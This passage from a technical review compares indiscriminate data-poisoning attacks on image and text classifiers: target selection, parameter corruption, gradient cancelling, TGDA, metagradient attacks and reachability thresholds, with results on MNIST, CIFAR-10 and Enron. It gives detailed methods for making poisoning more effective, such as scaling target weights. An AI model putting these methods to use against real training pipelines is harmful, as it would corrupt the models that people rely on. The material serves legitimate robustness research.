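| 10% | Original | 11.2% | 4,941.0 | 5,810 | 44.7% |
| 10% | Adaptive | 11.1% | 3,233.1 | 2,432 | 18.7% |
| 15% | Original | 16.7% | 5,428.4 | 6,762 | 52.0% |
| 15% | Adaptive | 15.5% | 4,641.6 | 3,206 | 24.6% |

The middle pair is the fairest comparison because the two targets have almost the same test error. In that pair, the adaptive target has 35% lower loss on the clean data and takes 58% fewer poisoning points to reach. In the other pairs, the adaptive target's test error is about one percentage point lower, which probably explains part of the reduction in points.

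Elsewhere in the paper, Suya and colleagues give lower counts for the original targets (1,737, 5,458 and 6,192) with the same stopping distance, and they don't explain the difference. Compared with those counts, the adaptive targets still need 23%, 55% and 48% fewer points.

An attacker can use clean loss to rank these targets, but not to forecast how many poisoning points each will need. Each one-unit reduction in total clean loss lowered the number of points needed by 1.7 for the 5% target, 2.0 for the 10% target and 4.5 for the 15% target. If regret and γ stayed the same, the theorem's guarantee would fall by at least 10 points per unit at this stopping distance.

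Much better targets may also exist. If the models have about the same error rate on the training data as on the test data, the original 10% target has a clean loss of about 3.4 per error and the adaptive one about 2.2. With the hinge loss, the minimum possible is 1 per error. A real model is unlikely to reach 1, since some correctly classified points also have a positive loss, but nobody has shown that 2.2 is close to the lowest achievable value.

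A second experiment in the same appendix compared the greedy attack using adaptive targets with the KKT attack using the original targets. The greedy attack needed far fewer poisoned points to reach 10% and 15% error. Both the attack and the target differed, but the target probably explains most of the gain for 10% error. When Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same original 10% target, the resulting test accuracies differed by at most 1.8 percentage points for each of the five numbers of poisoned points they tried.

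Suya and colleagues also tried a variation of this approach on the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether a person has a high income. The attacker wants to misclassify everyone in one low-income group, so all the useful targets have 100% error on that group and can't be ranked by error rate. They instead chose targets with a high loss on the group's training data and a fairly low loss on the clean data as a whole. For one group, the greedy attack with an original target still left 2.7% accuracy after about 1,490 poisoning points. With the new target, accuracy reached 0% after 1,252. For another group the gain was tiny, since the original target had brought accuracy down to 0.7% with about 1,260 points and the new one took 1,268 to reach zero.

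### A chosen target against attacks without one

These comparisons show that some targets are better than others, but not whether having a target helps at all. Suya and colleagues first compared the greedy attack with simply adding the label-flipped points. On MNIST 1–7, label flipping needed 6,510, 8,648 and 10,825 points to reach about 5%, 10% and 15% error. The greedy attack, aimed at models that label flipping had produced, needed 1,737, 5,458 and 6,192 points for the same errors.

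The greedy attack used 37% to 73% fewer poisoning points, partly because it stopped before its retrained models reached the error of their targets. The retrained models had 5.4%, 9.8% and 14.1% error, while their targets had 6.0%, 11.2% and 16.7%. The retrained models still came close to the intended error each time.

The next comparison used a 15% target from the adaptive recipe and gave every attack the same number of points. The other attacks on the SVM were the original min-max attack, a gradient attack by Biggio and colleagues, and an attack by Koh and Liang that estimates each point's influence on the trained model. The other attack on logistic regression was a gradient attack by Demontis and colleagues. The table gives the retrained model's test error. The clean errors were 1.1% for the SVM and 0.9% for logistic regression.

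| Learner | Attack | 5% poisoned | 15% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Greedy, with a target | 3.8% | 11.4% | 15.7% |
| SVM | Min-max, no target | 3.0% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| SVM | Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack | 1.3% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| SVM | Koh and Liang's influence attack | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Logistic regression | Greedy, with a target | 3.5% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Logistic regression | Demontis and colleagues' gradient attack | 1.8% | 2.4% | 4.3% |

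At a poisoning fraction of 30%, the attack with a target caused more than twice the test error of the best SVM attack without one. At 5%, the advantage was only 0.8 percentage points, or about 17 test images. At the more common fractions of 3% or less, a target may matter even less on this dataset.

The comparison also put the other attacks at some disadvantage. Suya and colleagues clipped those attacks' finished points to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1, which can undo much of a point's effect, whereas the greedy attack searched for valid images from the start. To save time, they also added 100 copies of each point from Biggio and colleagues' attack, which still took three days to run, and 10 copies of each point from Demontis and colleagues' attack. They found that copying weakened the Demontis attack by at most 0.3 percentage points at the smaller poisoning fractions, but they could not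 run the same check on the slower Biggio attack.

Suya and colleagues (2023) again used the adaptive recipe, because its targets led to retrained models with higher test error than the original recipe's targets did. They generated targets with errors from 5% to 70% and reported the best result. Because they still relied on label flipping and did not solve the capped problem directly, their results show the most damage these targets produced, and a better search could find more.

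### Where clean loss misleads

Clean loss doesn't depend on which inputs are allowed, but the allowed inputs determine how much the new points can offset the gradient from the clean data. The table shows how much this matters in the four-place example. It gives the smallest poisoning fraction that can bring the training gradient to zero at each of the three models with 50% error.

| Weights | Clean loss | Features kept within the clean range | No limit on features |
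|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.26) | 0.51 | 50% | 1% |
| (½, ½) | 0.75 | 50% | 25% |
| (0, ½) | 1 | 50% | any fraction above 0 |

If the poisoned features must stay within the clean range, halving the clean loss does not reduce the number of poisoned points the attacker needs. All three models misclassify the same half of the clean data, and under the hinge loss every misclassified point pulls equally on the weights, however wrong the model is. Each of these clean points pulls the first weight up by one unit. A poisoned point within the range can pull it down by at most one unit, so the attacker needs at least half as many poisoned points as clean ones.

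The upper limit on clean loss doesn't rule out the slightly tilted model, even though poisoning can't produce it. The clean model's largest loss on an allowed point is 2, so at a poisoning fraction of 30% the limit is 0.6, and the tilted model's clean loss is 0.51.

Without a limit on the features, clean loss can rank the targets in the wrong order. The model with the highest loss is the easiest to reach because half the clean points lie at a margin of 1, where they help keep the second weight fixed. The attacker can then cancel the pull on the first weight with a few very distant points. At a 5% fraction, for example, these points could be at (−19, 2) with the label +1.

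Real datasets also differ greatly in how much room they leave for poisoned points. Suya and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between the two class averages along the clean SVM's weights and divided it by the width of the allowed inputs in that direction. The ratio was 0.23 for MNIST 1–7 and 0.01 for Enron, so an attacker on Enron can place points much further out relative to the gap between the classes. This is consistent with attacks doing much more damage on Enron, but the extra room can't be the only cause, since the Enron classes also overlap much more.

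An experiment by Lu and colleagues isolates the effect of the inputs better. They attacked logistic regression on the full ten-digit MNIST, then clipped the poisoned points to the range of the clean data without changing the target or its clean loss.

| Poisoning fraction | Damage without clipping | Damage with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.79 points | 11.28 points |
| 10% | 63.83 points | 26.77 points |
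| 100% | 67.01 points | 28.99 points |

Clipping halved the damage at a 3% poisoning fraction, and adding more poisoned examples did not make up for the loss. Going from a 10% fraction to as many poisoned examples as clean ones added only 2.2 points of damage, while the target model itself would have caused 70.87. An attack that kept its examples within the allowed range throughout the search might do more damage than one that clips them afterwards, so these figures may overstate how much the input limit protects the learner.

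## Targets made by changing the trained weights directly

Label flipping barely lowers the accuracy of neural networks, so it is a poor way to produce a bad model to use as a target. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked MNIST with label-flipped digits at a poisoning fraction of 3%. Accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points for a fully connected network and 0.01 for a convolutional one. The min-max attack with a target did only slightly better, lowering accuracy by 0.22 and 0.06 points.

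An attacker can produce a much worse network by editing the clean model's weights directly instead of altering the training data. This is called parameter corruption.

### Moving the weights along the gradient

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* to find out how much a small disturbance to a trained network's weights could raise the loss in the worst case. Failing hardware and compression can cause such disturbances.

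Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the clean model $\theta_c$, and $a$ for the change to the weights. If $a$ is small, the loss rises by about $a \cdot g$. Among all changes of a given length, this is largest when $a$ points along $g$. With the length set by the relative weight change $\varepsilon_w$, the corrupted model is

$$\theta^* = \theta_c + \varepsilon_w \lVert\theta_c\rVert \, \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

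The change is an ordinary training step with the sign reversed, usually a much larger one, and it takes a single gradient computation. Sun and colleagues limit the absolute size of the change, and sometimes the number of weights that may change. An attacker can also confine the change to one part of the network, such as the last layer.

The baseline is a random change of the same length, which replaces $g$ in the formula with a vector of independent normal draws. In a model with many weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Logistic regression on the ten MNIST digits has 7,850 weights, so the first-order effect of a random change is on average about 0.9% as large as that of a gradient change. It is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so it averages to zero. Sun and colleagues proved that the expected rise in loss from a random change depends on the curvature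 of the loss and shrinks with the square of the change's length, whereas the rise from a gradient change shrinks in proportion to the length.

In experiments on a language model, a very small weight change along the gradient raised the loss by 0.044, while 99.5% of 10,000 random changes of the same length moved it by less than 0.00007. On CIFAR-10, changing each weight of a ResNet-34 image classifier by 0.001 in the direction of the gradient's sign cut accuracy from 94.3% to 36.1%. Random changes of that size had almost no effect.

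The attacker makes a corrupted model by changing the trained weights directly, whereas a label-flipped candidate comes from training on a dataset. There may therefore be no allowed set of points that would make a learner stop at the corrupted weights. Further training on the clean data would start to undo the change.

The method also conflicts with the advice to keep a target's clean loss low, because it moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Only the limit on the weight change restricts how much the clean loss rises.

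### How bad the corrupted models are

Lu and colleagues (2023) applied parameter corruption to three MNIST models and compared it with TGDA (total gradient descent ascent), the attack from their 2022 paper. TGDA works directly on the two-level problem, without a target model. It treats the problem as a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds.

The attacker in TGDA is itself a small neural network. It takes clean images with their labels and produces altered images with the same labels. In each round the attacker's network takes one step and the learner takes 20 training steps. The attacker's step follows

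$$-\,\nabla_{xw} f \,\bigl(\nabla_{ww} f\bigr)^{-1} \nabla_w \ell,$$

where $f$ is the learner's training loss, $\ell$ is the loss on validation data, $w$ is the learner's weights and $x$ is the poisoned data. From right to left, the three factors measure how the validation loss depends on the weights, how the trained weights respond to a push, and how the poisoned data push them. The attack never builds the inverse matrix in the middle. It uses an iterative method that needs only products of the matrix with a vector.

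The table shows the damage from each method. The corrupted models are evaluated without retraining, while the TGDA figures come from models retrained with a poisoning fraction of 3%.

| MNIST model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted, ε_w = 0.5 | Corrupted, ε_w = 1 | TGDA | Weight change under TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 22.55 points | 70.87 points | 2.79 points | 2.45 |
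| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 20.03 points | 66.90 points | 1.50 points | 0.55 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 24.78 points | 86.15 points | 1.11 points | 0.74 |

TGDA moved the weights about as far as corruption did, or further, but caused only a small fraction of the accuracy loss. The clearest case is the logistic regression model, where TGDA moved the weights by 2.45 times their original length and accuracy fell by less than 3 points. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy the model loses.

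The figures for ε_w = 1 are less impressive than they look, because a relative change of 1 is enough to set every weight to zero. The resulting model would give all ten digits the same score and be right about 10% of the time. Zeroing the weights would lower these models' accuracy by 82 to 89 points, more than the corruption did in each case. The column for ε_w = 0.5 is more informative, because a change of that size cannot set every weight to zero.

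### Random changes can do more damage

Lu and colleagues also tested random changes, and the results do not fit the theory well. The table gives the damage in percentage points, again measured without retraining.

| MNIST model | Direction | ε_w = 0.01 | ε_w = 0.1 | ε_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Gradient | 0.44 | 2.63 | 70.87 |
| Logistic regression | Random | 0.41 | 11.11 | 67.69 |
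| Fully connected network | Gradient | 0.41 | 0.99 | 66.90 |
| Fully connected network | Random | 0.42 | 15.37 | 65.27 |
| Convolutional network | Gradient | 0.39 | 0.44 | 86.15 |
| Convolutional network | Random | 0.29 | 27.13 | 79.87 |

At ε_w = 0.1, random changes did 4 to 62 times as much damage as gradient changes. For the convolutional network, a random change of 0.1 did slightly more damage than a gradient change of 0.5.

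Lu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One likely reason is that training has already pushed the gradient close to zero, so the first-order effect is tiny and the curvature of the loss matters more over a change as large as 0.1. Training also removes error fastest along steeply curved directions, so the remaining gradient may point mostly along flat ones, while a random change moves the weights somewhat in every direction.

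The difference between loss and error may matter too. When a model is right 99% of the time, much of the remaining gradient comes from the few examples it fits poorly. Moving the weights along that gradient makes the model more wrong about those examples, which raises the loss without adding many errors.

The reversal did not occur in the ResNet-34 experiments of Sun and colleagues, which put no cap on the number of weights changed. Gradient changes did more damage at every size until both methods had reduced the network to guessing. Sun and colleagues found that normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, were especially sensitive. The small MNIST models do not appear to have such layers.

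Gradient corruption therefore does not find the worst model at a given distance. The damage it causes is a lower bound on the most that a weight change of that size can cause. Random changes take little compute to generate, so they are worth including among the candidate targets, which the attacker can compare on validation data.

A random target may still be a bad choice for poisoning. The random change is likely to include directions in which the loss on the clean data rises steeply, and the poisoned points would have to cancel the large gradient this creates. Lu and colleagues did not report results for attacks that aim at the randomly changed models, so a model retrained on the poisoned data may not show the damage in the table.

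### What survives retraining

Lu and colleagues turned a corrupted model into a poisoning attack by using it as the target for gradient cancelling. They then retrained each learner from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together. The logistic regression target used ε_w = 1. For the two smaller networks, the damage done by the targets matches ε_w = 0.5, so the models that lost 67 and 86 points were not the targets tested.

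Besides TGDA, they compared the results with *gradient matching*, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2021 for targeted attacks. It starts from the clean model and a reversed loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class, so lowering this loss makes the model worse. The attack alters the poisoned points until their ordinary training gradient at the clean model points the same way as the gradient of the reversed loss. A learner at the clean model would then take its next step in a harmful direction.

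Gradient matching has no fixed target model. On a small regression problem, Lu and colleagues found that it led to a different model at each poisoning fraction, whereas gradient cancelling reached the same target every time.

The next table gives the damage, in percentage points, at a poisoning fraction of 3%. The target's own damage is the most that gradient cancelling would achieve if it reached its target exactly.

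| Dataset and learner | Target's own damage | Gradient cancelling | TGDA | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.87 | 22.97 | 2.79 | 3.33 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 20.03 | 6.10 | 1.50 | 2.82 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 24.78 | 9.55 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 4.42 | 5.53 |

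Gradient cancelling did at least twice as much damage as either alternative on every learner. Even so, the retrained models on MNIST showed only 30% to 39% of the target's damage. The share was higher for the larger networks, at 63% for ResNet-18 and 53% for ResNet-34.

With more poisoned points, the retrained models usually came closer to their targets:

| Dataset and learner | Gradient cancelling, 10% | Gradient cancelling, 100% | TGDA, 100% | Gradient matching, 100% |
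|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 63.83 | 67.01 | 8.97 | 12.13 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 9.77 | 12.05 | 5.49 | 4.03 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 20.10 | 23.80 | 4.76 | 6.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 17.21 | 9.80 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 14.33 | 10.85 |

The exception is the fully connected network, which reached only 60% of its target's damage even with as many poisoned points as clean ones. Its target also has the highest reachability threshold of the five.

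On ResNet-18, TGDA nearly caught up with gradient cancelling at a poisoning fraction of 100%. Gradient cancelling had little room to improve there because its target does only 21.69 percentage points of damage. An attacker with that many poisoned points would want a more damaging target. Keeping the target fixed can therefore make a large attack look weaker than it needs to be, though a target that is too ambitious can waste a small attack.

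The retrained networks' accuracy also does not prove that they reached the target weights. Many networks with different weights have similar accuracy, and retraining could have ended at any of them.

### How much of the gain comes from the target

Gradient cancelling beats TGDA by a wide margin in these tables, but it builds its poisoned points differently and also uses a corrupted model as its target. The margin alone is not enough to tell which difference matters.

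Another experiment by Lu and colleagues helps separate them. To check that gradient cancelling works with targets from any source, they ran TGDA on MNIST with a poisoning fraction of 100% and used the resulting models as targets for gradient cancelling. The results at a poisoning fraction of 3%, given in percentage points of damage, also allow a comparison in which only the target changes.

| MNIST model | TGDA | Gradient cancelling, TGDA's end model as target | Gradient cancelling, corrupted model as target |
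|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.66 | 22.97 |
| Fully connected network | 1.50 | 1.39 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.98 | 9.55 |

On these three models, replacing TGDA with gradient cancelling gained nothing when the target still came from TGDA. Replacing that target with a corrupted model then added 4.7 to 20.3 points, so nearly all of the improvement depends on the better target.

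The attack method still matters, because the corrupted model is useless to an attacker without a method that can target it. TGDA cannot take a target as input, so nobody can run the fourth combination, TGDA with a corrupted target. A fairer test of the method would give the same corrupted model to several model-targeted attacks, such as gradient cancelling and the greedy online attack, but Lu and colleagues did not run this test.

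Tests with TGDA's end models as targets also show that gradient cancelling can miss effective poisoned samples. At a fraction of 100%, TGDA's own poisoned data lead to those models, so a set of samples that reaches them exists. With the same number of samples, gradient cancelling came close on the neural networks, doing 4.99 points of damage out of 5.49 on the fully connected one and 4.68 out of 4.76 on the convolutional one. On logistic regression it did only 5.53 out of 8.97. It may well have missed better samples for the corrupted targets too, in which case those targets could do more harm than the tables suggest.

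A third difference is how freely each method can choose its inputs. The main gradient cancelling results do not keep pixels within the range of the clean images, whereas gradient matching searches near the clean data and TGDA starts from a network trained to reproduce clean images. Lu and colleagues' clipping test halved the damage from gradient cancelling to logistic regression at a poisoning fraction of 3%. It also cut the damage from 6.10 to 3.25 points for the fully connected network and from 9.55 to 5.87 for the convolutional one. Gradient matching did 2.82 and 2.01 points of damage to the same networks. On the fully connected network, most of gradient cancelling's lead over gradient matching therefore came from pixel values that a real image file could not contain.

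### Attacks since 2023

Gradient cancelling remained a standard baseline after 2023, and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) describes it as one of the most effective attacks. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses target weights differently, to estimate how hard a targeted attack on one chosen test example would be. It bases the estimate on weights that misclassify that example.

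*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) makes poisoned samples by inverting gradients. These samples reduced MNIST accuracy from about 96% with clean training to about 86–88% in nine of ten test conditions. Training lasted only five epochs, so this is a weaker test than retraining until the model stops improving.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to corrupted targets, an attack that has no target model. The attack computes the *metagradient*, the gradient of the final validation loss with respect to the poisoned data, taken through every step of training. Doing this directly would mean storing every intermediate state of the model, so the algorithm saves a few states and reruns the training between them. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images and labels slightly, trains a new model and repeats the process.

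They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, replacing 1,000 of 40,000 training images and keeping all pixels within the valid range. Accuracy fell about 14 points, from 92.4% to 78%. Gradient cancelling under the same limit lowered it by less than 1 point.

That is far below the 13.73 points in the 2023 results for CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the gap to the limit on pixel values. The limit may not explain the whole gap, because the network and training procedure also differ, and clipping on MNIST removed only about half of the damage. Replacing images instead of adding them probably matters little, since it made almost no difference to gradient cancelling on MNIST.

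The metagradient attack had its own advantage, since Engstrom and colleagues first modified the learner to make its metagradients useful. They changed the pooling layers, moved the normalisation layers and scaled down the output. When they trained an ordinary version of the network on the poisoned images, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This drop of 10.2 points was still more than ten times the drop from gradient cancelling.

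An attack of this kind is therefore worth including in tests of the worst damage to an image classifier, if the tester can train the model many times. Attacks that targeted corrupted weights gave the strongest results in the 2023 comparisons, but they relied on inputs that many real systems would reject.

The 2025 experiment does not show whether the corrupted target or gradient cancelling caused the weak result. A direct test would use the model that the metagradient attack produced as the target for gradient cancelling, with the same freedom to change labels. Valid images are known to lead to that model, so if gradient cancelling still did less than 1 point of damage, the cause would be the attack method. If it did close to 14 points of damage, the corrupted target would be the more likely cause.

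## Testing whether a target can be reached by adding data

An attacker with a list of candidate targets can rule some of them out before building any poisoned points. Lu and colleagues derived a test that requires only one pass over the clean data and no training. For a given target, the test computes the reachability threshold τ, the poisoning fraction below which no added data can produce that target.

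### The condition on the gradients

Write $w$ for the target's weights, $g$ for the average gradient of the loss on the clean points, and $p$ for the average gradient on the poisoned points, both measured at $w$. The target is reachable at a poisoning fraction ε if the attacker can find allowed points for which

$$g + \varepsilon\,p = 0.$$

This comes from dividing the earlier condition, that the clean and poisoned gradients sum to zero, by the number of clean points. When the poisoned fraction is 3%, $p$ must point in the opposite direction from $g$ and be about 33 times as long. The loss determines whether any poisoned points can produce such a $p$.

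In least-squares regression, an attacker can reach any target model $w$ by adding a single point, however large the clean dataset, if the inputs are unbounded. The loss is ½(y − w·x)² and its gradient is (w·x − y)x. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that a point with features $x = v$ and label $y = w \cdot v - 1$ has a gradient of exactly $v$. If the $n$ clean points have mean gradient $g$ at $w$, the attacker cancels them by setting $v = -ng$.

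The single poisoned point has to be very unusual, with a feature vector n times as long as the average clean gradient. When Lu and colleagues attacked a small regression problem, the poisoned points lay further from the clean data as the poisoning fraction fell. Hoang notes that limiting the size of the features prevents a single point from producing an arbitrary gradient. Least squares also needs a limit on the labels, because an attacker can often keep the gradient unchanged by shrinking the features by a factor of 1,000 and making the prediction error 1,000 times larger.

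### Deriving the threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression with two classes has the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y w·x is the point's margin under the target. The gradient at one point is −yx/(1 + e^m). Its inner product with $w$ is −m/(1 + e^m), which depends on the margin alone. Taking the inner product of the whole condition with $w$ therefore gives

$$\langle w, g\rangle = \varepsilon \times \text{average of } \frac{m}{1+e^{m}} \text{ over the poisoned points}.$$

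The left side is the rate at which the clean loss would rise if all the target's weights grew by the same factor. If it is positive, the clean data pull the weights towards zero, and the poisoned points have to cancel that pull.

A single point can only push so hard. If it lies near the boundary, m is small and so is the push. If it lies far out on the correct side, the target already fits it well and the gradient has almost vanished. The push is greatest at a margin of about 1.28, where it equals 0.278. This number is W(1/e), where W is Lambert's function: W(z) is the number u for which u·e^u = z. The poisoning fraction must therefore be at least

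$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w, g\rangle}{W(1/e)},\, 0\right\} \approx \max\{3.6\,\langle w, g\rangle,\, 0\}.$$

A target with ⟨w, g⟩ = 0.05, for instance, has a threshold of 18%.

If ⟨w, g⟩ is negative, the clean data push the weights away from the origin, and the poisoned points have to pull them back. A misclassified point's pull grows without limit as the point moves further from the decision boundary, so any positive fraction of poisoned points is enough and τ is 0.

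With two classes and unlimited inputs, the threshold is exact. At ε = τ, the attacker can make the gradients cancel by putting every poisoned point at $x = \alpha g$ with the label +1, where α = 1.28/⟨w, g⟩.

Other losses that depend on the margin have the same kind of threshold with a different divisor. For the hinge loss without a penalty, a point can contribute at most 1, so the divisor is 1 and τ equals ⟨w, g⟩ when that is positive. This gives the 1% and 25% for the two tilted models in the previous four-place table.

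### An example with three points

Lu and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three clean points. The points at (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are labeled +1, and the point at (0, 1) is labeled −1. The second feature is always 1, so its weight acts as an intercept.

The positive points lie symmetrically around the negative one, so the best first weight is 0. With weights (0, b), the model gives every point the same probability of being positive, e^b/(1 + e^b). Two of the three labels are positive, so the best probability is 2/3. This gives b = ln 2, so the clean solution is w* = (0, ln 2).

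Suppose the attacker's target is 2w* = (0, ln 4), which gives every point a probability of 4/5. This model makes the same predictions as the clean model, so it does no damage, but it still takes a lot of poisoned data to produce.

At 2w*, each positive point contributes −1/5 to the gradient of the second weight, and the negative point contributes 4/5. The total is 2/5, so the average clean gradient is g = (0, 2/15). Then ⟨w, g⟩ = (2/15) × ln 4 = 0.185 and τ = 0.185/0.278 = 0.664, which Lu and colleagues round to 0.67.

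With three clean points, that means two poisoned ones. Two copies of (0, 1) with the label +1 are enough. Each contributes −1/5, so together they cancel the 2/5. The training data then have four positive labels and one negative, which matches the target's probability of 4/5.

The clean solution needs no poisoned points because its gradient is already zero. Shrinking the weights further, to ½w*, makes ⟨w, g⟩ negative.

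| Target | Probability of a positive label | ⟨w, g⟩ | Fraction needed, no limit on features | Fraction needed, second feature fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½w* | 59% | −0.028 | any fraction above 0 | 13.8% |
| w* | 67% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2w* | 80% | 0.185 | 66.4% | 66.7% |

If the second feature is an intercept, an attacker cannot choose its value, so the last column is the realistic one. Fixing that value hardly changes the amount of poisoned data needed to reach 2w*, but it raises the amount needed for ½w* from almost nothing to 13.8%. If the attacker could choose the value, a single poisoned point could produce ½w* even if the clean data held 1,000 copies of each point, but it would have to lie at about (0, 243) with the label −1.

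Lu and colleagues also ran gradient cancelling on this example at a poisoning fraction of 0.52. With 2w* as the target, the gradient never reached zero at any learning rate they tried. When they divided the target's weights by 1.1, which lowers τ to about 0.51, the attack succeeded immediately.

### Equal damage, unequal thresholds

Lu and colleagues mapped targets that all have 0% accuracy but different thresholds, using their OR dataset of 50 slightly scattered copies of each of four points. When they ran the attack at different poisoning fractions, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only once the fraction reached the threshold τ.

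The four-place example gives a sense of how far apart the thresholds can be. With logistic loss, these four targets all misclassify every point:

| Target's weights | τ, no limit on features | Where the poisoned points go | Fraction needed within the clean range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 263% | (−1.28, 0), label +1 | 272% |
| (−0.5, 0) | 112% | (−2.56, 0), label +1 | 165% |
| (−0.1, 0) | 19% | (−12.8, 0), label +1 | 111% |
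| (−0.01, 0) | 1.8% | (−128, 0), label +1 | 101% |

An attacker limited to a 3% poisoning fraction could produce only the last of these models, and only by adding points 128 times further out than any clean point. If the poisoned features must stay within the clean range, each of these targets requires more poisoned points than clean ones.

### Halving the weights

The four targets in that table are the same classifier with its weights scaled by different amounts. Smaller weights make it less confident without changing its predictions, so the attacker has a smaller gradient to cancel.

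Lu and colleagues tested this on ten-digit MNIST by halving the weights of their corrupted target models. The table gives the damage to the retrained models in percentage points.

| Model | Target | τ | 3% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 100% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Original | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Logistic regression | Halved | 0.54 | 44.11 | 67.22 | 79.55 |
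| Fully connected network | Original | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| Fully connected network | Halved | 1.41 | 9.29 | 11.01 | 15.33 |
| Convolutional network | Original | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| Convolutional network | Halved | 0.42 | 12.03 | 21.55 | 24.56 |

Halving the target model's weights nearly doubled the damage to logistic regression at a 3% poisoning fraction, with no extra poisoned points and almost no extra computation. Anyone measuring worst-case damage should therefore try each target at several scales. The gain was much smaller at 10%, where the original target already worked well.

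Shrinking a target all the way to zero has drawbacks. The poisoned points have to lie further and further out, as in the four-place example. When the target's weights are tiny, a small miss during retraining can also change many predictions. The original-scale results come from attacks with no limit on pixel values, and Lu and colleagues report no clipped results for the halved targets, so the gain on valid images could be considerably smaller.

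Halving every weight in a neural network can change its predictions. If the layers have intercepts, the effects of the weights and intercepts shrink by different amounts as the signal passes through. Halving only the last layer, including its intercepts, avoids the problem.

In the table, the logistic regression target lowers accuracy by 70.87 points at either scale, but oddly, the model retrained with the halved target and a 100% fraction lost 79.55 points. Retraining must have missed the target and produced a model that happened to be less accurate.

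### How well τ predicts the result of an attack

The MNIST thresholds should be interpreted with care because they come from the two-class formula, and MNIST has ten classes. With c classes, the largest push from a single point is W((c − 1)/e), which is about 0.278 for two classes and 1.10 for ten. The threshold that Lu and colleagues proved for ten classes is therefore about four times smaller than the one they report. For the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, it is about 11 times smaller. They chose the two-class version because it matched their attacks better.

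| Dataset and learner | Reported τ | Proved threshold | Share of target's damage at 10% poisoned | Share at the reported τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 115% | 29% | 90% | 98% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 248% | 63% | 49% | 95% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98% | 25% | 81% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 129% | 33% | 76% | 92% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 108% | 10% | 65% | 92% |

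At the reported τ, gradient cancelling did nearly as much damage as the target itself would. The two-class figure is a useful guide to how many points this attack needs to come close to its target.

The two-class formula does not give a valid lower limit for ten classes, as another result from the same paper shows. Lu and colleagues calculated τ for the logistic regression model that TGDA had produced on MNIST with a poisoning fraction of 100%. The two-class formula gives 233%, which wrongly implies that a fraction of 100% could not have produced the model. The ten-class formula gives about 59%, which is consistent with the 100% that TGDA used.

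The proved threshold applies only to reaching the target exactly. At a 3% fraction, all five targets in the table were provably out of reach, yet aiming at them still did 6 to 23 points of damage. With logistic regression, a 10% fraction was about a third of the proved threshold, yet the attack did 90% of the target's damage. Discarding every target whose τ exceeds the available fraction would have excluded all of these targets.

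Lu and colleagues also tested whether the attack fails when the poisoning fraction is below the threshold τ. They fixed the fraction at 100% and gave the attack MNIST targets with increasing values of τ. When τ was above the fraction, the gradient levelled off above zero. This agrees with the theory, but the gradient would also level off if the attack had got stuck, which weakens the evidence. On two-class problems, they found that τ became more conservative as the number of features grew, which they attributed mainly to the difficulty of getting the attack to converge.

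### A lower bound on the number of points

Suya and colleagues proved a different limit, which can serve as a second screen. Let $v$ be any other model, $C$ the total loss on the n clean points, $R$ the penalty on large weights and λ its strength. To produce the target $w$ exactly, the attacker needs at least this many poisoned points:

$$\frac{C(w) - C(v) + n\lambda\,[R(w) - R(v)]}{\max_{(x,y)}\,[\ell(v; x, y) - \ell(w; x, y)] + \lambda\,[R(v) - R(w)]}.$$

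The numerator is the rival model's lead over the target on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poisoned point can reduce that lead. If the rival leads by 300 and each poisoned point can reduce the lead by at most 2, the attacker needs at least 150 points. With fewer, the rival would still be ahead of the target. Every rival gives a valid lower bound on the number of points needed, so the best bound is the highest one found.

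The earlier comparison between the all-zero weights and the reversed classifier is a case of this bound, and so is τ. For two-class logistic regression with no penalty in the loss, the formula gives n times τ when the rival is a very slightly shrunken copy of the target.

The bound has an advantage over τ when the inputs are limited, because the maximum in its bottom line covers only the points that the attacker may use. For the target (−0.1, 0) in the four-place example, the bound gives the correct 111% when computed with a slightly shrunken rival, while τ gives 19%.

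Suya and colleagues looked for good rivals among the models that their greedy attack passes through on its way to the target. They applied the bound to the attack's final model, which was close but not identical to the intended target.

| SVM dataset and intended error | Points the attack used | Lower bound | Bound as a poisoning fraction |
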